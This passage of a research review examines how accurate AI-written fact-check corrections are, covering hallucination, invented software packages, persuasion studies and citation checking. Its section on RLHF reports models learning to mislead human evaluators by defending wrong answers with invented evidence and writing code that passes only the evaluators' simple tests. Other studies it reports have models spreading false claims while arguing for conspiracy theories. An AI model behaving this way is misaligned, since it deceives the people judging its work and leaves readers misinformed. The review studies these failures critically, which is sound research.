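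When the prompt stated that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. These models could abstain when told to, but they didn't by default.

### Is hallucination unavoidable?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that some errors are unavoidable. Its main proof assigns a number to every possible model and every possible question. It then defines the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

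The logic is sound, but the proof defines the truth specifically to contradict the models, so it shows nothing about how often they fail on questions people ask. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because that too differs from the defined answer. Another of their proofs uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. The proof lets the model answer only yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues describe refusing to answer as a sign of incompleteness, which is a different fault from stating a falsehood.

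OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint, argues that no model will ever answer every question correctly, but that hallucination isn't inevitable because a model can abstain. The preprint describes a trivial program that never hallucinates. It answers questions from a stored list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the bound, because abstentions are far more common in the program's output than in the training data. Its δ is therefore large, and the bound no longer implies that it must make errors.

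OpenAI is right about the logic, but abstention doesn't remove the practical problem. If a model is meant to answer whenever it is more than 75% confident, it should answer when it is 80% confident. Even if that confidence is accurate, one in five of those answers will be wrong. To avoid all errors, the model would have to answer only when certain, which would leave it with little to say about breaking news.

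Models vary widely in how well they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 invented species and allowed them to reply "NA" if they didn't recognise one. The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, a small model, to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5-nano did slightly better than the full GPT-5 (2.5%), which fits OpenAI's argument that a model doesn't need to know much to recognise that it doesn't know something. But Llama 3.2 3B is also small. The test also can't show whether a model abstains only when it should, because a program that answered "NA" to every question would have got a perfect score.

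### How models commit to an answer

A model might state a falsehood because it doesn't detect that the question is unanswerable, or because it does detect this but its output isn't affected. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of the second problem in ten fairly small models (3 to 14 billion parameters). The test questions included some with no known answer and others whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information.

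Before a model writes its first token, it scores every possible token. The researchers calculated a margin by taking the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracting the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

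In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The margin therefore partly reflected whether a question was answerable, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

A model of this kind processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds to a running total. Nguyen and colleagues identified a small group of components, typically about 5%, that strongly affected the margin. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Multiplying the output of the components that favoured answering by ten almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but multiplying the output of those that favoured abstaining by a thousand still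 left many unsupported answers.

However, the components that favoured answering also helped the models tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When the researchers removed these components, the models got worse at telling them apart and so answered more often, not less.

The models also abstained on 32% of the questions they could have answered. If the only problem were a habit of guessing learned from exam-style scoring, most of their errors should have been answering when they should have abstained. They seem to be poor at deciding when to answer. A small program that read the same components decided correctly 12 percentage points more often, which suggests that the models contain information they don't use.

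This applies only to unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up many of the errors in corrections. A model that has learned an outdated rule, for instance, may have no internal sign of doubt.

### Invented software packages

Code makes it easy to check whether newer models invent less. Programmers build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of software listed in public registries, so it is possible to look up whether a package that a model names exists. In a 2024 test of 16 models, Spracklen and colleagues found that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned on average, and open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

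In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries.

| Model | Invented, as share of package mentions | Responses with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
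| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

None of the five models did better than the best model of 2024, and the comparison may even favor the five. Churilov's live checks lowered their error rates by about a fifth, mostly because earlier versions of the study had counted correct import statements as errors, and the 2024 figures have not been corrected in the same way.

However, the typical model has improved a great deal. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, is less than a quarter of the 2024 average for open models. The result therefore suggests that the best rate has stopped falling, at least for models that write package names from memory.

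Churilov's study is weaker evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Two of the five models are from their makers' smaller ranges, and Churilov ran one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with minimal reasoning to save money. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly a third of the prompts, which is why it has the lowest rate per response but the highest rate per mention. None of the models could look anything up, whereas a coding agent can check a registry before recommending a package. But the prompts had been public since January 2025, so some models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

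The study doesn't test why models invent packages, but all five models invented the same 104 names, which is evidence against random guessing. If five models each guessed an unknown birthday at random, they would all agree about once in 18 billion tries. Just over half of the shared names are a single character away from a real package's name, and Churilov suggests that models pick up informal names from the same tutorials or apply a naming convention too widely. Such errors come from learned patterns, so they may persist even in a model that has stopped guessing about things it has never seen.

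## Are more convincing explanations less accurate, and do readers notice?

Getting a language model to state more facts usually makes it more convincing. In the largest experiments, it also increased the share of those facts that were wrong. But models arguing against false beliefs have persuaded people with hardly any errors, so the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy depends a good deal on what the model is arguing for. Readers are poor at telling accurate explanations from inaccurate ones.

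### More facts and more errors

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The model was told to argue for a fixed position on the issue. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Persuasion was measured as the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

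To make the models more persuasive, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point opinion shift that two open Llama models produced without it. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations added almost nothing. OpenAI's post-training seems to have made a bigger difference than either method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size.

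The prompt also affected how persuasive the model was. The most successful of the eight prompts told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and moved opinions by 10.6 points. A basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points. Prompts to appeal to participants' moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, did worse than the basic prompt. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points.

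The methods that increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of checkable claims. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Across all the combinations of model, training and prompt, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion. The claims probably caused much of the increase in persuasion, but the researchers randomised only the prompts, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change the tone and length of the replies.

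To check accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each one from 0 to 100. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint, two professional fact-checkers also graded 198 of the messages, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the program's. That is high, but all 198 came from the older GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them to range evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes them easier to rank than a typical set, in which most messages are fairly accurate.

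| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt | +2.3 points (all models, against the basic prompt) | −10 to −16 points (newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, against other prompts) |
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

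Although the facts-and-evidence prompt asked for high-quality facts, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with it, compared with 78% with other prompts. At those rates, a participant heard at least 15 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones with the facts-and-evidence prompt, and at most about 8 and 2 with the others. The model may have run out of relevant facts it could state reliably and moved on to less reliable ones, much as it would on a test that rewards guessing, but the experiments didn't test that explanation. The imitation training is an exception to the pattern, since it made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

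### Do the errors themselves persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the view that false claims come with making many claims, rather than being more persuasive themselves, as they could be if a model invented exactly the fact its argument needed. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. After they adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive.

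The fabrication test is weak because the model hardly followed the instruction. The share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, or one more in every 40, and so small a change is unlikely to affect opinions. The comparison across conditions is better evidence, although the differences in accuracy were side effects of other changes.

Whatever the mechanism, optimising a model only for persuasion is likely to produce more errors. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. In those conversations the model made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

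The problem should be smaller for published corrections, because most are short. A Community Note of 280 characters has room for only two or three claims, so there is less need to go beyond the facts an AI model is most likely to get right. Short text can still be persuasive, since a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as a conversation did.

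### Conversations with believers in conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had earlier found large effects with almost no errors. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it, and the evidence for it, in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to respond to that specific evidence, then tried to talk most of them out of the theory over three rounds of conversation. The rest talked to the model about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

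Belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment after two months and found no significant change in belief since the conversation. In Hackenburg's experiments, by comparison, only about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month.

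A professional fact-checker assessed 128 claims from conversations about 11 kinds of conspiracy theory, and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. With so few claims, the real share of faulty ones could be as high as 4% even if the claims were independent, and it could be higher because claims from the same conversation aren't independent. But 4% would be far below the 19% that Hackenburg's checker rated inaccurate.

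Of the participants, 1.2% named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, and this result was significantly different from the result for other theories. The group was tiny, so this is only weak evidence that the model persuaded people because the facts supported its arguments.

The main result has held up in later work. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that short conversations also reduced belief in these long-standing theories. In three more experiments with GPT-4o, belief fell by 11 to 13 points among people who were unsure about a theory. However, Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on all of these studies, and a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

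### The same model on the wrong side

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the three GPT-4o experiments and gives the best evidence on why the earlier findings differ. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. An AI fact-checker with web access scored the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100, and scores below 40 counted as false.

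| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory: change in belief | False claims | Arguing against it: change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | 26.5% | −12.1 points | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | 22.8% | −12.9 points | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | 5.9% | −11.0 points | 4.0% |

The same automatic check rated 91% of the theories false, so a model arguing for one was nearly always defending a falsehood. The standard GPT-4o's share of false claims was five times as high when it argued for a theory as when it argued against one. This probably explains much of the gap between the two earlier studies. A model disputing a popular conspiracy theory can draw on many well-documented facts, while one defending an arbitrary position on housing or immigration may have far fewer, and facts may not settle the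 issue.

The two studies' prompts differed too. GPT-4 Turbo had to answer the particular evidence that a believer had raised, which limited what it could usefully say. Hackenburg's most persuasive prompt instructed models to give a large quantity of facts, and accuracy fell most in newer models, to which GPT-4 Turbo's results don't apply. Some of the remaining difference in accuracy comes from how the claims were graded. The human fact-checker found no false claims among 128, whereas the automatic check rated 4.5% of the standard GPT-4o's claims against conspiracy theories as false. Some of those claims were probably true, but others may be real errors, since the 2026 prompt allowed the model to lie.

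The instruction to stay accurate made no significant difference to how well the model argued against conspiracy theories. When the model argued for them, the instruction cut its effect by roughly two-thirds. This was partly because in about 15% of those conversations the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. False claims therefore seem to help a model defend a false conclusion, which makes it doubtful that errors are always just a by-product of volume. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of false claims, because a model told to be accurate may also hedge more.

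Accurate claims can also mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores, the models without the accuracy instruction still raised belief in the theory by about 11 points, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Scoring each claim separately would not detect this.

An AI-written correction resembles the successful conspiracy dialogues only if its verdict is right, because the model can be both convincing and accurate when the post is false. A model that wrongly decides a true post is false, as GPT-4 did with the Ohio fire, is in the same position as the models that argued for conspiracy theories. Pushing it to be more persuasive would probably produce more false or misleading support for the wrong verdict.

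The fourth experiment used newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Of the three models that mostly complied, Claude raised belief the most and had the smallest share of false claims. Three models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the result fits the view that a large number of plausible claims persuades people whether or not most of them are false.

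### What readers notice

Participants in the first of these experiments showed little sign of detecting the falsehoods. They rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against them (4.1 and 3.8 out of 5), although the arguments for them had more than twice the share of false claims. They also felt they had learned more from the model that argued for the theory, and thought the two models were about equally unbiased. The experiment isn't a pure test of whether people can spot errors, because participants had picked theories they half believed. The model arguing for a theory was therefore partly agreeing with them, and people tend to be less critical of those who agree with them.

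Some participants apparently came to believe a theory without being ready to endorse it publicly. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for it, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

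Corrections also worked when they came immediately. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points and ended below its starting level. Someone who reads a false correction online usually isn't told that it was false.

Zhou and colleagues tested written corrections on 988 American adults. Each read a post and one reply to it from GPT-4, MUSE or a Community Notes volunteer. Before and after reading the reply, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they believed the post and how likely they were to share it. They also rated how trustworthy the reply was.

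MUSE's replies raised readers' correct belief that a post was misleading from 4.5 to 4.9. GPT-4's replies produced no significant change, yet readers trusted them almost as much, rating them 6% more trustworthy than the average human notes, compared with 8% for MUSE's. Fact-checkers had found GPT-4's replies completely factual much less often than MUSE's, so trust was a poor guide to accuracy. It was also a poor guide to whether a reply would change belief, because the most trusted replies, the high-helpfulness human notes, had no significant effect either.

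The lack of a measured effect for GPT-4 doesn't show that readers noticed its errors. If the four kinds of reply were equally common, about 250 people saw each, and the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in a group that size. Zhou and colleagues also report averages for each source, not separate results for true and false replies. The best test would be whether readers trusted GPT-4 less when it was wrong.

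Corrections were somewhat less effective when readers were told whether a person or an AI had written them. Correct belief averaged 4.4 among those readers and 4.7 among readers who weren't told. Most of the difference came from GPT-4's replies and the average human notes, while MUSE's replies worked about equally well either way. Readers may discount a weak correction more when they know its source, but that would also make them resist a weakly written one that is true.

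DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) did analyze the AI's right and wrong verdicts separately in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true, and asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact-checks by people, and some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

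ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true, called four false and gave uncertain verdicts on 13. Human fact-checks raised participants' "discernment", the share of true headlines they believed minus the share of false ones they believed, by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when participants had to see them, but this change was not statistically significant.

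People followed ChatGPT's mistakes. Belief in the true headlines it called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9. That rise suggests that some readers take "I don't know" as a sign that a claim might be true. Together, these two groups of headlines, six in all, account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment (20% of the true headlines × 12.75 points, plus 10% of the false ones × 9.12 points).

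This is good evidence that readers don't reliably catch a wrong verdict, but weaker evidence about AI fact-checking in general. The human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, where ChatGPT helped little because it couldn't confirm recent news. A current model with web search would confirm many more. The test of misleading verdicts also used only four headlines. Participants knew when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, while the group that saw human fact-checks was told only that they would see fact-checking information, so the label may explain some of the difference.

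People who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were 29 percentage points more likely to believe headlines that it had correctly labeled false. The fact-checks may not have caused this, since people may have opened them for headlines they already found plausible.

Explanations make overconfidence worse when readers can't judge them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024), people read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers scored these estimates by expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that are right. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap is 30 points.

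People's calibration error was much larger than the model's, mostly because they overestimated its accuracy. The model's standard explanations therefore left out information it had about its likely errors. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Hackenburg's participants responded similarly to extra claims. A writer who wants a correction to persuade therefore has a reason to make it long, and readers can't take its length as evidence that it is right.

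### Training on approval

If people can't tell a convincing answer from a correct one, training a model on their approval can teach it to be convincing. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. An error that raters overlook doesn't lower the model's score, and a confident defence of that error may raise it.

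Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, during which they could read the story, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. They earned more for correct judgements.

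After RLHF, evaluators approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
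| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model learned to write code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. Its code was also harder to read. The researchers then tried a detector that had been nearly perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on their models.

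The story experiments have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training cut each story, typically about 5,000 tokens long, to fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The trained model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't reward it for being correct, so it could only learn to sound right.

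Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer Llama model, gave both models the full story and had the answering model reason before it replied. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people. The programming experiment has a milder form of the same fault, with roughly a third of its problem descriptions cut short.

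According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation. That is a weak defence of the story experiments as a model of ordinary RLHF, because a developer would try to avoid training on questions that the model can't answer. But the results still show that when neither the writer nor the grader has the evidence, approval depends mostly on plausibility. The same could well happen with corrections of breaking news, and when Community Notes raters vote without opening the links.

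Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that Wen's experiments show how large the effect is when paid annotators supply the feedback.

Hackenburg and colleagues later ran a much larger test of a related idea, using a reward model that picked replies purely for their predicted effect on opinion. The Llama models became about a third more persuasive, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. That drop matters, but it is small compared with Wen's figures. The 12.5-point fall between the two versions of GPT-4o is more worrying because it happened in a commercial product. The researchers couldn't see OpenAI's training methods, so they couldn't tell whether rewards for approval had caused it.

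## How far do web search, revision and abstention reduce the errors?

Developers can give a model search results before it writes, have it revise its draft after a checker finds faults, or get it to say when it doesn't know. All three reduce the number of false statements. However, search still leaves many citations that don't support the sentences they're attached to, and revision and abstention usually remove true statements along with false ones.

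### How MUSE searches

Zhou and colleagues describe every step of their system, MUSE:

1. A language model turns the post into several search queries, which separate its claims and leave out opinions and emojis. If the post has a picture, other programs first read any text in it and recognise public figures.
2. Google returns pages for each query, and MUSE discards those that are too unlike the post.
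3. MUSE sorts the remaining pages by publisher, using a website's ratings for factuality and bias. The top tier has 118 publishers, such as the CDC and *Nature*, the middle tier has 2,123 and the bottom tier 204.
4. A model reads the pages in that order. From each, it quotes up to two paragraphs that directly refute the post and up to two that do so by supplying context. MUSE stops once two pages refute the post, or when it runs out of credible pages.
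5. The model writes a reply from the quotations, their dates and their links. Its instructions tell it to favour facts from close to the date of the post.

This takes about two minutes and costs about 20 cents per post.

For posts with pictures, the researchers also tested versions of the system with one part removed. The full system's overall quality score was 25% higher than without retrieval and 33% higher than without image analysis. Image analysis mattered at least as much as retrieval, probably because the system often searches for the wrong thing when it can't see the picture. The researchers didn't test removing only the publisher ranking or only the stopping rule, so how much each contributes is unknown.

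Search greatly improved references. Nearly all of MUSE's links opened, and the fact-checkers judged 96% of them relevant. Zhou and colleagues reported that 2% of its references failed, compared with 43% for GPT-5.5 without retrieval. Much of this improvement is automatic, because MUSE copies addresses from pages it has already opened. A page could also be judged relevant without supporting the sentence that cited it.

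The fourth step is biased because the prompt requests only paragraphs that refute the post. Few pages will refute a true post, so MUSE keeps searching until it runs out of credible pages. True posts therefore get the most thorough search for faults, which may be why MUSE added a caveat in its reply to the accurate post about small businesses.

### What search can't repair

Search can't find evidence that hasn't been published yet. According to one post in the MUSE sample, Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, had reportedly been fired that day. MUSE labelled the post potentially misleading because there was no official confirmation. That caution is sensible, but MUSE would presumably have produced the same reply if the report had been true but not yet announced. GPT-4's output also stated that there was "no record" of the Ohio fire, although it hadn't searched, and a reader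 can't tell such a denial from one based on a search. Zhou and colleagues say that a system should express uncertainty in such cases, but they didn't systematically test whether MUSE can identify them.

Publisher ratings don't help when a reputable page is out of date. In the election audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, nearly every model gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature, although all could search the web. An instruction to favour recent facts helps only if the search finds the new rule. Requiring two refuting pages adds little protection if both copied the same news agency report.

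The most common remaining fault is a citation that doesn't support its sentence. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, chosen to be difficult. Its automatic judge opens each cited source and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't contain what the model attributes to it. Web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate, from about 60% to just over 30%. GPT-5.2 with search also failed about 30% of the time.

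According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. Across seven models, 50–90% of responses contained some unsupported material. The two results are compatible, because if each statement independently has a 30% chance of being unsupported, only about 17% of five-statement answers will be fully supported.

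*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions. An automatic judge found that the cited text supported only 47.1% of the statements with a direct citation. The judge was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the figure to 56.7%. About 43% therefore lacked support, compared with about one in nine AI Overview claims in the Washington University study. Medical questions may be harder, but different judges and rules for matching claims to pages could also explain much of the gap.

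Even a real paper on the right subject may give only partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open models on unsolved questions in biomedicine, and their answers cited 4,649 papers that exist. A language model judged that 37.4% of these citations supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. The broad "partly supported" category could include cautious findings that the model reports as firm, which is the fault most likely to mislead a reader of a correction.

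One cause seems to be that models add citations out of habit. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compared claims that four small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) took from supplied passages with claims they made from memory. The models attached a citation to 89–100% of the claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. Each model made only 35 to 70 claims from memory, and larger models may do this less often. But the result shows that a citation needn't mean the model used the source.

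A claim with a bad citation may still be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims unsupported by the cited pages were supported by other pages that the search had returned. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored 3.33 for factuality, slightly below the 3.47 for claims supported by their own citations. *OpenBioRQ* likewise detected no link between citing the wrong paper and giving an otherwise poorly grounded answer. But a reader can't check a claim by opening a bad link, and someone who already doubts a correction may reject it even though it is true.

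Models also overstate how relevant a source is. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six AI systems papers related to a research question and examined cases where they described a paper as a near match. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such descriptions. When the systems checked these descriptions themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones. These small samples suggest that a model can catch many of its own errors when it is made to check.

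### Checking a draft and rewriting it

In *FACTCORRECTOR* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues automate that second look. Their system, FactCorrector, splits a finished answer into atomic claims and fetches the top three Google results for each. A language model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages agree with one another. The system then combines these estimates:

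$$P(\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_j f_j(\mathbf{x})$$

**x** is one possible way of labelling each claim and passage true or false. Each $f_j$ is the number for one estimate or one starting belief, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting belief for every claim is 0.5.

Suppose one page contradicts a claim with a probability of 0.9 and another supports it with a probability of 0.8. If FactCorrector treated both pages as completely reliable, the weight for "true" would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 and the weight for "false" would be 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09. The claim's probability of being true would then be 0.04/0.13, or 31%. FactCorrector labels a claim false if this probability is below 50% and true if it is above. A claim with no evidence either way stays at exactly 50% and gets the label "unverified".

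A model then receives the false claims with the relevant evidence and rewrites the answer, leaving out the unverified claims. FactCorrector scores the new version, keeps it only if its precision has risen, and repeats the process until the score reaches a target or stops improving. This takes a lot of computation, because an answer with seven claims and 21 pages needs up to 147 comparisons in each round.

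The researchers also built a benchmark, VELI5, from 17,522 answers to questions on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half are the forum's most popular answers, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. These may be easier to find than the errors models make by accident. The researchers describe the benchmark's corrections as ground truth, which overstates their reliability because FactCorrector itself wrote them.

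On 200 of these answers, FactCorrector raised precision by an average of 21 percentage points across four open models. With Llama 3.3, precision rose from 78% to 97%. But telling the models to correct the answers from memory raised precision by 17 points, so the searching and comparing added only about four. The test also favours FactCorrector, because the program that scored the results also guides its revisions. FactCorrector discards any revision that this program scores lower, so it is almost bound to do well on the test.

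A small human evaluation is more informative. Annotators examined 30 corrected answers, which had averaged 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims before correction. FactCorrector properly corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims and failed to fix another 26.4%. It also lost 27.7% of the correct claims. On average, it therefore fixed about 1.6 incorrect claims per answer, left 0.6 unfixed and lost 1.2 correct ones.

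Correction did not make the answers less relevant, at least by a lenient standard. The annotators rated 27 of the 30 original answers fully relevant to the question, and 29 of the corrected ones. But an answer can lose a quarter of its correct content and still address the question. This measure also would not have detected the error in the reply to Ananda-Rajah, where the revision corrected a percentage but described the wrong group of people.

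### When revision makes a text worse

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested the systems on 100 true statements. Each came with one passage that supported it and one that contained misinformation. The table shows how many statements still had the same meaning afterwards, according to an LLM judge. RAC is an earlier system that checks each claim only against its own search results.

| Method | Mixtral 8x22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Granite 4.0 small | gpt-oss-120b |
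|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | 87 | 60 | 78 | 66 |
| RAC | 87 | 77 | 73 | 89 |
| Rewriting from memory | 30 | 17 | 17 | 37 |
| Rewriting from retrieved passages alone | 10 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

This tests over-correction directly, which Zhou and colleagues couldn't do because their sample was mostly misleading posts. FactCorrector changed the meaning of between 13 and 40 true statements out of 100. The test is severe because half of the evidence was false, but a fact-checker investigating a widely shared rumour may face a similar mix. Some of the changes may only have added detail. But the very low numbers for plain rewriting suggest that a model told to correct a text tends to change it even when it contains no error.

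Revision also did harm when the original was already good. The researchers took 200 answers to history questions, which typically had a precision above 89%. When gpt-oss-120b rewrote them from memory, the average loss was equivalent to a fall from 90% to about 55%. FactCorrector's versions were, on average, as accurate as the originals or slightly better. The researchers say that all the rival methods made these answers worse, but in their own results RAC improved them with two of the four models. It is safer to revise only after a checker has found a specific error, and to keep the original unless the new version is clearly better.

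### Three small critics

MisMitiFact, the system by Xu and colleagues that revised the reply to Ananda-Rajah, trains its small critics (for numbers, entities and topic) on data made from published fact-checks, so no one has to write criticism by hand. If a journalist wrote that 7,636 people were sleeping rough, the training program replaces that number with 122,494, another figure from the same evidence. The number critic learns to respond that 122,494 is wrong and that the correct number is 7,636. The entity critic learns from swapped names in the same way.

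The small critics produce 0.925 critiques per second, while Llama 2 produces 0.165 when it writes feedback on its own drafts. But Llama 2's feedback was better in the homelessness example because, unlike the small critics' feedback, it mentioned that the reply hadn't addressed the 66% of rough sleepers who are men.

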